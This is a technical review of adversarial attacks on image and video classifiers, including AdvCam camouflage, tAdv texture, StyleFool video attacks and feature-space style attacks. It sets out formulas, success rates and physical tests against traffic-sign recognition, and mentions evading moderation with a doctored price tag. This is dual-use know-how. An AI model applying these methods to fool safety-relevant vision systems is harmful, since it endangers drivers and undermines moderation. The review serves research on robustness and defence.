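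Research on image borders offers broader evidence that changes away from the object can fool a classifier. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018) describes a thin border that the attacker adds around a picture, leaving the picture intact. The same border works on many images, so the attacker needs to compute it only once. *Sparse-RS* (2020) describes a black-box attack that changes only the outermost 3–5% of the pixels. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (2023) describes an attack that starts at the edge and widens the altered strip until the classifier makes a mistake. It succeeded on an average of 95.2% of images across six convolutional networks and a vision transformer. However, the strip could cover close to a third of the picture, so it may well include part of the object.

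An attack hidden in the background is also harder to use on a street, because a moving camera captures the same sign against a different background from each position. A poster behind the minivan, for example, may soon drop out of view. The 2022 survey lists this among the main obstacles to using background changes against real objects. The off-target examples are more relevant to an attacker who controls the finished photograph, such as a seller who uploads a picture of a banned item with a doctored price tag.

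### What two copies of VGG-19 can test

Duan and colleagues call their threat model "gray-box". They build the attack on one VGG-19 network and test it on another, trained separately on ImageNet. The attacker therefore knows the target's architecture and training data but not its parameters.

This rules out one trivial explanation for the attack's success, that it exploits a quirk of one set of parameters. Two networks with the same design end up with different parameters if, for example, their training starts from different random values, and an attack that fools both must exploit something they have in common.

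The test does not show how well the attack transfers to a less similar network, such as a ResNet, a vision transformer, or a network trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between less similar networks, so two networks with the same architecture and training data are a fairly easy case. The label "gray-box" can also mislead, because *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses it for transfer in general, including transfer to very different architectures, which Duan and colleagues did not try.

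AdvCam's published tests use only VGG-19, but the method isn't limited to that network, because the network that measures style need not be the one under attack. In Luo and colleagues' similar method, VGG-19 measures style while ResNet-50 and other networks serve as the surrogate. Irshad and colleagues nevertheless describe AdvCam as specific to VGG-19, which is one of their reasons for leaving it out of their comparison of success rates.

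### Preparing for the printer and the camera

A digital attack reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker made it, but a printed one must be photographed first. The printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker does not know the camera's distance or angle, or the lighting. Patterns that depend on exact pixel values may therefore stop working.

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues developed. At each step the attacker applies random changes to the image, such as a small rotation or a change in brightness, and lowers the average adversarial loss over them. The 2022 survey describes their best-known result, a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from many viewpoints.

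AdvCam uses a related method. It applies a transformation T, made up of a rotation, a change of size and a colour shift that imitates a change in lighting, and places the result on a background o from a photograph of a real scene. The loss becomes

style loss + content loss + smoothness loss + max over T of λ · adversarial loss(o + T(x′))

Duan and colleagues describe this as similar to expectation over transformation but "without expectation". Taken literally, the maximum means that the attacker improves the image under whichever transformation is currently least favourable. This can select a different image than averaging would. Suppose that image A has adversarial losses of −6, −6 and +1 under three lighting conditions and image B has −2 under all three, where a positive value again means that the correct class is still ahead of the target. Averaging selects A, which has the lower mean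 loss but fails under the third condition. Minimising the maximum selects B, whose highest loss is −2 compared with +1 for A, and B succeeds under all three conditions.

However, the text accompanying the formula describes T as a random transformation, so it is unclear whether the attack searches for the worst case or draws a new transformation at each step. Drawing a new one takes less computation and behaves more like averaging over time.

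In their own attack on traffic signs, Ji and colleagues average over four random draws per step, with rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, changes in size and contrast of up to 10%, and changes in brightness of up to 20%. A wider range prepares the attack for more situations but makes it harder to find one pattern that works in all of them.

Unlike some other physical attacks, AdvCam has no term that penalises each pixel for its distance from the nearest colour the printer can produce. Camouflage may partly make up for this, since a reference photograph of rust or bark contains mostly muted colours that printers handle well, but Duan and colleagues did not test this.

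### Three physical scenarios

For the physical tests, Duan and colleagues photographed an object with a Google Pixel 2 phone, computed the attack on the source network, and printed the result on A4 or A3 paper. They put the print on the object or replaced the object with it, then took 20 new photographs with the same phone from various angles and distances. The target network then classified these photographs.

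The AdvCam paper compares AdvCam with two other attacks, AdvPatch and PGD. AdvPatch uses a conspicuous, undisguised printed patch. PGD is the norm-bounded attack, and the paper tests it with limits of 16, 32, 64 and 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. It shows the result for the smallest limit that worked.

| Object | Camouflage | Wrong class | Result for PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Wood texture | Street sign | Worked only with a limit of 128, and was easy to see |
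| Jersey | Pikachu logo | Irish terrier | Failed even with a limit of 128 |
| Street sign | Stains in three styles | Barbershop | No comparison shown |

In the tree scenario, a self-driving car might see a sign where there is none, and in the street sign scenario it would miss a real one. Duan and colleagues present the jersey scenario as a way for the wearer to protect their identity, but the classifier only labelled the garment. Its mistaking a jersey for a terrier is weak evidence that a system that detects people or recognises faces would be fooled.

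The comparison with PGD supports the main idea behind AdvCam. A limit of 128 lets a pixel change by half of the full range, so an attack of that size is visible. If a physical attack has to be large enough to see, it makes sense to make it look innocent. PGD may be stronger than these results suggest, because Duan and colleagues do not say whether they prepared it for changes in rotation, lighting and background as they did AdvCam.

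The AdvCam paper also reports no success rates for any of the three scenarios. It defines a physical success rate, based on how the target network classifies the new photographs, but the results consist of example pictures and a statement that the stained signs fooled the classifier with high confidence. The examples show that a printed AdvCam pattern can work, but we can't tell how many of the 20 photographs in each scenario fooled the network.

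Later studies measured physical attacks more fully. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) tested printed stop signs pinned to a white wall by moving a camera towards them from far away, as if driving through the sign. None of the six models mistook an unaltered control sign for the target class. Visible attacks succeeded more often than inconspicuous ones, which suggests that disguising an attack can weaken it, though not necessarily to the same degree for AdvCam. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an overall success rate of 83.3% for DiffSign, which changes a sign's appearance with a diffusion model. Its developers filmed signs outdoors from up to 30 metres away, in sunshine, under cloud and at night.

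Duan and colleagues tested with still photographs, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) found that most physical experiments likewise use a stationary camera. It also found that researchers have no common test procedure. The other 2022 survey lists AdvCam among the methods that work only in static scenes. The 20 photographs covered several viewpoints, but a driving system processes many successive frames of a sign, and misclassifying one of them may not matter.

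### Doing without manual choices

Duan and colleagues say the main limitation of AdvCam is that the attacker has to choose both the region and the style by hand. They planned to automate this with semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The limitation is somewhat awkward for them because they excluded an earlier attack on road signs from their comparison for needing manual design in each case.

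It also makes AdvCam hard to evaluate. Irshad and colleagues' other reason for leaving AdvCam out of their comparison of success rates is that it has no clear rule for choosing the style reference. Duan and colleagues did use a rule in some of their digital tests, taking a random second image of the same class as the reference, but they still marked the object by hand. Their most striking pictures, with the price tag and the posters, depend on a person noticing a good place to hide the attack.

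Ji and colleagues' TSEP-Attack automates the choice of region and style reference for traffic signs. A segmentation model finds the outline of the sign. Because the model sometimes also picks out letters and symbols, the method keeps only the largest outer contour. It then turns this contour into a narrow ring along the sign's edge, which leaves uncovered the numbers and arrows that drivers look at. The style reference is the original content of the ring, so the attacker does not need another image. A generator network fills the ring with a new pattern, and a Gram-matrix loss on VGG-19 features keeps the pattern close to the original surface.

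They also found a practical way to combine colour and texture. Matching fine texture is of little use while the ring has the wrong colour, so they multiply the texture loss by

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(τ − ΔE)))

where ΔE is the visible colour difference between the ring and its surroundings, τ is a threshold, and k sets how abruptly the function switches. With a large colour difference, g is close to 0 and the optimiser works mainly on colour and on fooling the classifier. At the threshold g is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the colours come to match. Ji and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% for this untargeted attack. Their printed tests covered distances of only 0.5 to 1.5 metres and angles of up to 15 degrees, much closer than a car would be when it has to react to a sign.

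Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, apply style matching to the border of the whole image. The region is the same for every photograph, and the original border again serves as the reference. Earlier border attacks could fill the strip with any pattern that worked, which made it easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues add a loss that penalizes differences between the deep features of the new border and those of the original.

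For targeted attacks, they combine this with the cross-entropy. For untargeted attacks, they use a margin loss, typically the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, together with a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones. This probably pushes the image strongly towards misclassification until a wrong class scores highest, and weakly afterwards, so that further optimisation can mainly improve appearance. AdvCam's adversarial loss, by contrast, keeps pushing after the attack has succeeded.

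Zhang and colleagues report that the structural similarity between altered and original images was 8.8% higher than with the best previous border attack. This score compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images. The middle of the picture is unchanged, so the gain must come from the border, but the score doesn't measure whether a person would notice the strip. Against classifiers with adversarial training, the new attack succeeded about four times as often as the earlier one. That ratio would fit a rise from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%, and the second would be much worse for a defender.

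## Can borrowed texture alone fool a classifier?

tAdv and AdvCam both combine the look of a second image with the gradient of a classifier, so a high success rate doesn't reveal how much the texture contributed. One way to find out is to switch off the classifier's gradient and count how many pictures still fool it.

### tAdv without the cross-entropy

tAdv weights its texture loss by α and the cross-entropy for the target class by β. With β = 0, the attacked classifier drops out of the objective. The optimiser then only brings the photograph's VGG-19 statistics closer to those of the texture source. Bhattad and colleagues tried several values of both weights against ResNet-50 and measured targeted success:

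| | α = 250 | α = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (texture only) | 25.00% | 99.61% |
| β = 0.001 (standard) | 97.99% | 99.27% |

The results at α = 250 are easy to believe. Texture from a picture of the target class moved one photograph in four into that class, far above chance for a network with 1,000 classes, and the cross-entropy loss moved most of the rest. At α = 500, texture alone seems to be enough, but there are several reasons to doubt that it is. If it were, an attacker could get ResNet-50 to give almost any chosen answer with only VGG-19 and a suitable picture of the target class.

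When β = 0, α should hardly matter. The total loss is then α times the texture loss, so doubling α doubles the loss everywhere without moving its minimum. The optimiser's steps should also stay about the same, because tAdv uses L-BFGS, which roughly divides the slope of the loss by its curvature to set each step, and doubling α doubles both. The scale of the loss can still affect details, such as the length of the first step or a fixed threshold for stopping. Unless such a detail cut most of the runs short at α = 250, the pictures should be nearly the same at α = 250 and α = 500, and success rates of 25% and 99.61% are hard to reconcile.

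The result also fits badly with how well tAdv's images fool other networks. ResNet-50 plays no part in making an image with β = 0, except perhaps in the choice of texture source. Such an image should therefore fool other ImageNet networks about equally well, since they are also known to rely heavily on texture. Yet Bhattad and colleagues found that only 19.12% of the images made at α = 1000 fooled ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, even though any wrong answer counted. The comparison is indirect because those images were made with the cross-entropy switched on, but it would be odd if a small push against ResNet-50 cancelled the texture's effect on ResNet-152.

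After JPEG compression at quality 75, a fairly mild setting, only 31.49% of the α = 1000 images still fooled ResNet-50 itself. This also hints that the texture alone didn't determine the class, since a texture strong enough to do so ought to survive more often. However, JPEG does remove some of the fine detail that makes up tAdv's texture.

The success rates for β = 0 and β = 0.0001 differ at α = 250 but are identical, to two decimal places, at α = 500 and every higher α in the grid. Raising α from 250 to 500 only halves the relative weight of the cross-entropy term, so it is hard to see why the term would make a difference at 250 but none at 500 or above.

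### What could explain the result?

The simplest explanation is a mistake in the table. If the results for β = 0.0001 were entered in the β = 0 row from α = 500 upwards, this would explain the identical figures, the sudden jump and the poor transfer. The 25.00% would then be the only real measurement of texture alone.

ResNet-50 might also have influenced the pictures through the nearest-image rule, but this can't explain the jump, because the rule works the same way at every α. The rule compares network features, and if those came from ResNet-50, the chosen texture sources might suit that network slightly better than other networks. But the rule selects for similarity to the photograph, which doesn't guarantee a strong push towards the target class.

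A stopping rule could also raise the success rate, because an attacker who checks the classifier during the attack and keeps a picture that works gets more than one try. But only the three-round version of tAdv includes such a check, and with β = 0 it could only choose among three pictures. A programming error that left the cross-entropy on would explain the high success rate at α = 500, but it should also have raised the rate at α = 250.

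A direct test would take little work. Someone could make the pictures once with β = 0, using a texture source chosen without ResNet-50, and run the same files through several networks. Until then, 25% is the safer estimate of what tAdv's texture achieves alone, though it comes from a single setting.

The evidence is better for what the gradient can do without a helpful texture. When Bhattad and colleagues took the texture from a random picture, tAdv still reached 99.67% targeted success on ResNet-50. A random picture will rarely show the target class, so nearly all of the movement toward that class must have come from the gradient.

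### Lightly stylised cats

An attacker may be content with any mistake, and an early experiment suggests that texture can cause one much more easily than it can make a classifier pick a chosen class. In *Cats to crazy quilts*, Prabhu (2018) took 200 random photographs of cats and restyled them all with one image from a collection of textures. Prabhu used a ready-made style-transfer network, so the restyling required no gradients from a classifier. The style strength was set to 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the animals still looked like cats.

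IBM's Watson image-recognition service, which Prabhu could use only through its public interface, mislabelled 195 of the 200 pictures, often with high confidence. Its most common answers, "crazy quilt", "camouflage", "mosaic" and "patchwork", covered more than half of the pictures. The label could change abruptly. In one series, the service recognised a cat with at least 0.97 confidence up to a weight of 0.1, but at 0.15 its top answers were "cellophane" and "moth". Prabhu considered the pictures at these two weights virtually indistinguishable.

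The common answers suggest that the service named the texture instead of the animal. This may not be an error, because Watson returned general tags for anything in a picture, including colours and objects, and "patchwork" may be a fair tag for a photograph covered in a patchwork texture. Prabhu himself asked whether a synthetic, stylised cat should count as a cat, and pointed out that the service also labelled a cat figurine "cat". He presented the work as a question about true labels and explicitly not as a new attack. It covered only one kind of animal and one texture, which he chose partly on a hunch that texture was the right thing to disturb.

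### How StyleFool chooses a style

A later paper, *StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), attacks C3D and I3D, two networks that recognise human actions in short video clips. It uses styling as a first step, then measures how much more work is needed to fool the network. The attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only the top label and its confidence for each clip submitted.

StyleFool first looks for a style image with colours similar to the clip's. It divides the pixels of the clip's first frame into three groups by repeatedly splitting them at the median of the colour channel with the widest range, then takes the median colour of each group. It does the same for every candidate style image. It places these colours in a cone-shaped space based on hue, saturation and brightness, and adds up the distances between each of the clip's three colours and each of the candidate's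 three.

This sum of nine distances does not always favour the best match. Suppose, for simplicity, that the clip's colours lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a single scale. A style image with exactly the same colours scores 40, while one with all three colours at 5 scores 30 and so counts as the closer match. The published formula therefore somewhat favours uniform images near the middle of the clip's palette.

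For an untargeted attack, StyleFool picks the image with the lowest sum. For a targeted attack, it takes candidates from the target class and also tests how strongly the classifier associates each one with that class. It repeats the image to make a motionless clip, submits the clip, and records the confidence if the target class comes out on top. Otherwise the score is zero. The attacker then minimises

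colour distance + μ · (1 − target-class score)

with μ = 10,000. The colour cone has a radius of 50 and a height of about 87, so two colours are never more than 100 apart and the nine distances never exceed 900 in total. A difference of 0.09 in the target-class score thus outweighs even the largest possible difference in colour. Colour mainly decides between images that the classifier recognises about equally well.

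### Why styling moves a clip towards an error

StyleFool restyles the frames using the content, Gram-matrix style and smoothness losses that AdvCam also uses, and adds a penalty for flicker between consecutive frames. It takes its features from VGG-19 and does not use the video classifier at this stage.

Cao and colleagues explain the effect in terms of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Li and colleagues had proved that matching Gram matrices brings the distribution of one image's features closer to another's. If the video classifier relies on features similar to those of VGG-19, restyling a clip after an image of "archery" should also bring the clip's features in the classifier closer to those of archery. This explanation needs evidence from the classifiers themselves, because it assumes that their features resemble VGG-19's.

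Before styling, C3D gave most clips a confidence of 1.0 in their original class. Styling lowered that confidence considerably and raised confidence in the target class. In the untargeted setting, styling alone caused C3D to misclassify more than half of the clips from UCF-101, a collection of YouTube videos showing 101 kinds of action. The share was about 75% in a small pilot study that applied one style to many clips. Styling may not have caused all of these errors, because C3D also mislabels 15.1% of ordinary UCF-101 clips. Styling did not move every clip into a chosen target class, so a targeted attack usually needs further changes to the clip.

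### What the queries add

The last stage estimates the missing gradient by trial and error. The attacker adds a pattern of random noise to the clip and submits it, then subtracts the same pattern from the original clip and submits that version too. The difference between the two confidences shows whether adding or subtracting the pattern helps the attack. Averaging these results over many patterns gives the gradient estimate, which PGD uses to change the clip.

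An untargeted attack starts from the stylised clip and changes it until the classifier mislabels it. A targeted attack starts from the video that supplied the style image, which belongs to the target class, and moves it step by step towards the stylised clip while keeping the target class as the top label. It succeeds once the result is within 0.05 of the stylised clip, on a scale from 0 to 1. The finished video is therefore a stylised clip with a norm-bounded perturbation added.

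Cao and colleagues ran StyleFool on 100 videos each from UCF-101 and HMDB-51, a collection of film and web clips. Every attack succeeded within the limit of 300,000 queries. The best comparison is with an attack by Ilyas and colleagues that uses the same query method without styling. The table shows the average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

| Classifier and videos | Targeted, StyleFool | Targeted, no styling | Untargeted, StyleFool | Untargeted, no styling |
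|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 65,066 | over 209,847 (62%) | 3,811 | 24,202 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 35,232 | over 96,563 (96%) | 1,526 | 6,631 |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 30,876 | over 91,495 (95%) | 6,643 | 25,187 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 23,556 | 64,047 | 2,013 | 7,234 |

Styling cut the number of queries by well over half in every row. It also loosened the constraint on StyleFool, which only has to end close to a stylised clip that may already look quite different from the original, while the unstyled attack has to end close to the original itself. The average reduction was smaller compared with V-BAD, a stronger attack designed for video, at 43% for targeted attacks and 53% for untargeted ones. The targeted attacks needed roughly 5 to 23 times as many queries as the untargeted ones, which again suggests that style is better at causing a mistake than at producing a specific one.

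Cao and colleagues also compared ways of picking the style image, using C3D and 25 clips from each dataset. Targeted attacks on UCF-101 used an average of 52,285 queries when the style was picked at random, 77,642 when it was picked by colour alone, 55,534 by target-class confidence alone, and 44,096 by both criteria together. The order was the same on HMDB-51. Picking a style that the classifier confidently assigns to the target class therefore did no better, by itself, than picking at random. This is some evidence against the idea that the style's class draws the clip towards the target, but with so few clips, and query counts that ranged from about a hundred to more than 250,000, the differences could be chance.

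Another comparison supports styling more clearly. Cao and colleagues replaced the stylised clips with adversarial videos made with V-BAD against I3D, and ran the same query stage against C3D. The targeted attack on UCF-101 took an average of 130,116 queries, twice as many as with styling. Unlike the stylised clips, the adversarial videos had to stay within a norm bound, so part of styling's advantage may come from making a bigger change.

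Cao and colleagues saved even more queries by raising the final limit from 0.05 to 0.20, which cut the average for targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101 from 65,066 to 6,553. But a targeted attack starts from a video of the target class, and at 0.20 that video was still visible in the result.

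## Can an attack put a limit on the change of style?

tAdv holds the borrowed texture back by stopping early, and AdvCam can confine it to one region. Neither sets a maximum for how far the style itself may move, as ε does for pixels in a norm-bounded attack. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, introduced an attack that does. It treats the mean and standard deviation of each channel as the style of a picture and changes only those numbers. In its main version it needs no texture source, because it strengthens or weakens features that the photograph already has.

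### Renormalising a channel

The attack builds on a fast form of style transfer from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. Gatys and colleagues adjusted pixels over and over until the feature statistics matched. Huang and Belongie change the features directly, in one step, and a second network called the decoder turns them back into a picture. If a channel of the photograph has responses B with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new responses are

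B′ = σˢ · (B − μ) / σ + μˢ

where μˢ and σˢ come from the same channel of the style reference. Take channel 1 from the first worked example, (1, 0, 2, 1), with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71. If the style reference has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.41, the channel becomes (2, 0, 4, 2). The third position still has the strongest response and the second the weakest. Xu and colleagues call this pattern of ups and downs the shape of the features, and they treat it as the content of the picture.

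### Training the decoder

For ImageNet photographs, the encoder is VGG-19 up to the first layer of its fourth group, which has 512 channels. The decoder learns to turn these features back into pixels. Huang and Belongie trained theirs to combine everyday photographs with the styles of paintings. Xu and colleagues wanted results that look like photographs, so they trained their decoder on pairs of images from the same class.

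Call the two images p and q. The encoder computes the features of both, and the renormalisation formula gives p's features the means and standard deviations of q's. The decoder turns the result, B′, into an image r. Training adjusts the decoder to minimise the sum of

- content loss = ‖f(r) − B′‖
- style loss = Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(r) − μₗ(q)‖ + ‖σₗ(r) − σₗ(q)‖ )

where f is the encoder and the sum runs over one layer from each of VGG-19's first four groups. This content loss differs from the one in AdvCam, which compares the new image with the original photograph. Here the comparison is with the restyled features, so the loss is low when encoding the decoded picture gives back what the decoder received. Xu and colleagues add on their conference poster that they also perturbed the features during training, to prepare the decoder for the inputs an attack would produce.

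The pairing assumes that two images of the same class share their content and differ in style, which is only roughly true. A spaniel on a lawn and a spaniel on a sofa also differ in their backgrounds, and channel means partly depend on how much grass the picture contains. The decoder therefore learns some of the scene as style. The layout always comes from the first image, which limits the harm.

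### Searching for an error

During the attack, the encoder and decoder stay fixed. The attacker encodes the photograph and looks for better statistics. In the main version, which Xu and colleagues call feature augmentation, each channel gets a factor a for its standard deviation and a factor b for its mean:

B′ = a · (B − μ) + b · μ

Both factors must lie between 1/1.5 and 1.5 for untargeted attacks, and between 1/2 and 2 for targeted attacks. Xu and colleagues set the limit on the logarithm of the factor, so halving a value counts as much as doubling it. With two factors for each of 512 channels, the attacker searches over 1,024 factors instead of 150,528 pixel values.

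Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, write out the objective for an untargeted attack, with the weight that Xu and colleagues used:

total loss = 128 · adversarial loss(x′) + ‖f(x′) − B′‖

Here x′ is the decoder's output. The adversarial loss is a margin loss on the top five classes, which presumably pushes the correct class out of the classifier's top five predictions. The second term is the content loss again, which steers the search away from style changes that the decoder can't render. The gradient passes from the classifier back through the decoder to the factors.

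The optimiser makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues found that PGD-style steps, which use only the sign of the gradient, led to a large content loss, so they used the full gradient and cut off extreme values. Liu and colleagues still got good results from sign steps after adding momentum (which carries over part of the previous gradients) and randomly resizing the image. Against a group of three classifiers whose gradients they used, their version succeeded on 95.5% of images with a maximum factor of 3.5, and the original succeeded on 54.2% with a maximum factor of 3.

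### One channel in numbers

The table applies several pairs of factors to the channel (1, 0, 2, 1), using the limit of 1.5.

| Factor for deviation (a) | Factor for mean (b) | New responses | New mean | New deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0, 3, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.83, 2.17, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | (0.67, −0.83, 2.17, 0.67) | 0.67 | 1.06 |

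The order of the responses is the same in every row. In the third row, the channel is flatter and higher, so a feature that was absent from the second position now appears there weakly. The last row has a negative response, which no real image can produce because the encoder ends with a ReLU. The decoder can only approximate such features, so the content loss rises.

A channel that doesn't respond anywhere in the photograph has a mean and standard deviation of zero, and multiplying them by any factor leaves them at zero. The attack can therefore spread or amplify a feature that the encoder finds in the photograph, but it can't introduce one that is missing.

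When Xu and colleagues changed only the means, the attack mostly affected the background and the overall colour tone. Changing only the standard deviations mostly affected the shape of objects and their relative colours. With a deeper encoder, the attack altered outlines and textures as well as colours.

### Mixing the styles of several images

The second version, feature interpolation, does use style references. The attacker supplies several example images and replaces the photograph's statistics with a weighted average of theirs. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so if the examples have means of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 in some channel, the new mean has to lie between 0.8 and 1.6.

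This limit is different because it depends on the examples, not on the photograph. If a photograph's mean in that channel is 2, it has to change by at least 0.4, even if a smaller change would fool the classifier. A reader also can't judge the size of the permitted change without seeing the examples. Xu and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly and used feature augmentation by default.

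### Compared with the Gram matrix

Like any method that uses only means and deviations, renormalisation ignores the correlations between channels, as *Style Spectroscope* (2022) points out.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Style Transfer via Feature Transforms*, showed how ignoring the products of different channels can harm ordinary style transfer. They compared two ways of changing the features. One matched the full distribution of responses in each channel separately, and the other matched the covariance matrix, which is a Gram matrix computed after subtracting the means. The channel-by-channel method transferred the overall colour well but broke patterns into pieces. They also asked 80 people to pick their favourite result from five methods. The covariance method got 30.3% of the 1,200 votes and Huang and Belongie's method 24.9%. However, the original Gram-matrix method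 of Gatys and colleagues got only 16.4%, so including the products does not by itself make people like the result. Huang and Belongie also got similar pictures when they trained their decoder with a Gram-matrix loss.

The missing products matter less to the feature space attack than to AdvCam. AdvCam has to produce convincing rust, which requires certain features to occur together, while the feature space attack only has to keep the photograph looking like itself. Because its factors are always positive, the correlation between any two channels is the same in B′ as in the original features. The attack therefore can't introduce new combinations of features, but it preserves the photograph's own, at least until the decoder turns the features back into an image.

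*Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) notes that Gram matching can't distinguish a set of features from its negative. Matching means can, but the difference rarely matters for VGG-19, whose responses are never negative after the ReLU. It may explain why style transfer works worse with a version of the network that centres its features on zero.

The main advantage of using means and deviations is that the attacker can limit the change of style directly. The search adjusts the factors themselves, so the attacker only has to keep them within the limit.

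### What the bound covers

Liu and colleagues turned the bound into a distance, the largest factor by which any channel's mean or deviation has grown or shrunk. A distance of 1 means no change. They gave each photograph its own limit, since some photographs need less change than others. Their attack raises the limit in five stages and stops when a set of classifiers not used to compute the gradients gives the correct class a low enough probability. With each method at its best setting, this attack fooled an unseen network more often than one with a fixed limit, but it did not make the average change of style smaller.

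The distance describes the features that go into the decoder, not the picture that comes out. Xu and colleagues measured how much the pixels changed in their attacks on hardened ImageNet classifiers, meaning classifiers trained to resist pixel changes:

| Untargeted setting | L₂ distance from the original |
|---|---|
| PGD | 9.24 |
| Encoding and decoding only, no change of style | 44.67 |
| Feature space attack | 54.89 |

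Even with every factor set to 1, the attacker doesn't get the original photograph back, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Much of the pixel change comes from this error, so the large pixel distances that Xu and colleagues report are poor evidence of how much the style changed.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that a picture looks natural. Human judges mostly preferred this attack's pictures to those of several other unrestricted attacks, but they chose them over the originals less often at the highest limits. A follow-up, *D2B* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2020), drops the distinction between style and content. It limits how far each neuron's response may move, based on the neuron's normal range.

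### Success against hardened models

Training against pixel changes gave little protection. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested a hardened ImageNet classifier that labelled 61.25% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 12.50% under untargeted PGD and to 1.25% under the untargeted feature space attack. For targeted attacks, the figures were 42.60% and 11.41%. Reconstruction alone didn't lower accuracy, which was 64% on images that had only gone through the encoder and decoder. The comparison favours the style attack, which may change pixels far more than PGD, and Xu and colleagues say they don't mean to claim superiority. Liu and colleagues attacked another hardened classifier without access to it and cut its accuracy from 80.3% to 47.8%, while their best pixel attack cut it only to 78.1%.

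Detection worked no better on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. One detector adds noise to an image and measures how the network's features change. It caught 99.61% of PGD images but only 0.04% of feature space images, a lower rate than the 0.95% of ordinary photographs it flagged by mistake.

### Training on changes of style

The obvious defence is to train on the attack. Xu and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and compared it with training on PGD and on a texture attack based on the one by Bhattad and colleagues. The last three columns give untargeted success rates.

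| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Feature space attack | Texture attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| On PGD | 78.1% | 94.0% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| On the texture attack | 76.9% | 95.7% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| On the feature space attack | 82.4% | 73.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Training on the feature space attack cut that attack's success rate from 100% to 73.3%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by almost ten points. Training on either the feature space attack or the texture attack barely helped against the other. The two attacks seem to exploit different weaknesses, although both count as changes of style.

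PGD training looks more effective here partly because its test was easier. The PGD attack in the test had half the pixel limit used in training (4 instead of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale), whereas the feature space attack ran for 2,000 steps in the test and only 400 in training. Feature space training also ran for 25 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the others. Adding attack steps during training stopped helping after about 200, but a deeper network lowered the attack's success rate to 66.4%.

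### AdvBN

Wu, Shu and colleagues (2020) use almost the same formula purely for training in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*. Their method, AdvBN (adversarial batch normalization), inserts a layer into the classifier, near the start for ResNet-50. For each batch of training images, this layer searches for the factors a and b that most increase the classifier's error. The later layers then learn to classify both the altered and the unaltered features. AdvBN needs no decoder to turn the altered features back into an image, because they go straight to the next layer.

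It computes the means over a whole batch of 256 images, so every image gets the same factors. The limit is also much looser. The standard setting allows factors from −0.1 to 2.1, and a negative value of a inverts a channel, so that its strongest response becomes its weakest. The exponential form that Xu and colleagues use rules this out.

Wu and colleagues wanted classifiers that cope with ordinary changes in appearance as well as attacks. After 20 rounds of extra training, a ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings rose from 7.4% to 11.9%, and its accuracy on normal ImageNet images rose from 76.1% to 77.0%. The trained network keeps separate normalisation statistics for normal and altered features, and part of the gain on repainted photographs depends on which set is used at test time. With the normal set, accuracy reached only 9.0%. *Randomized Adversarial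 Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* (2023) describes a related training method that pushes the style of each example towards a randomly chosen wrong class.

Training with AdvBN gave little protection against deliberately harmful styles. Wu and colleagues added a decoder to turn the altered features into pictures for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 1.6% of them correctly, and one trained with AdvBN classified 4.7% correctly. Combining AdvBN with other training methods raised this to 8.6% at best. Reconstruction caused part of the damage, since the ordinary network scored only 45.8% on pictures that went through the same encoder and decoder with no change of style. An attack of this kind on an ordinary classifier therefore needs a test with the decoder alone before its success can be credited to style.

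## Should styling and attacking be done together or in turn?

AdvCam minimises all its losses together, so every step changes both the look of the camouflage and its effect on the classifier. In *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023) argue that the losses are hard to balance, that the optimisation is unstable, and that the finished pictures still contain visible artefacts. They prefer to style the photograph first, without using a classifier, and then attack the styled picture with Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to keep the picture realistic.

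The objection is plausible because reducing the style loss may require darkening a pixel that has to be lightened to reduce the adversarial loss. The best compromise differs from picture to picture, which is why Duan and colleagues have to search for a new λ each time. But Xue and colleagues report the instability only as a star rating, with one star for AdvCam and two for Diff-PGD, and don't measure it.

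### Cleaning a picture with a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to pictures and teach a network to remove it. A noisy picture has the form

noisy picture = √a · picture + √(1 − a) · noise

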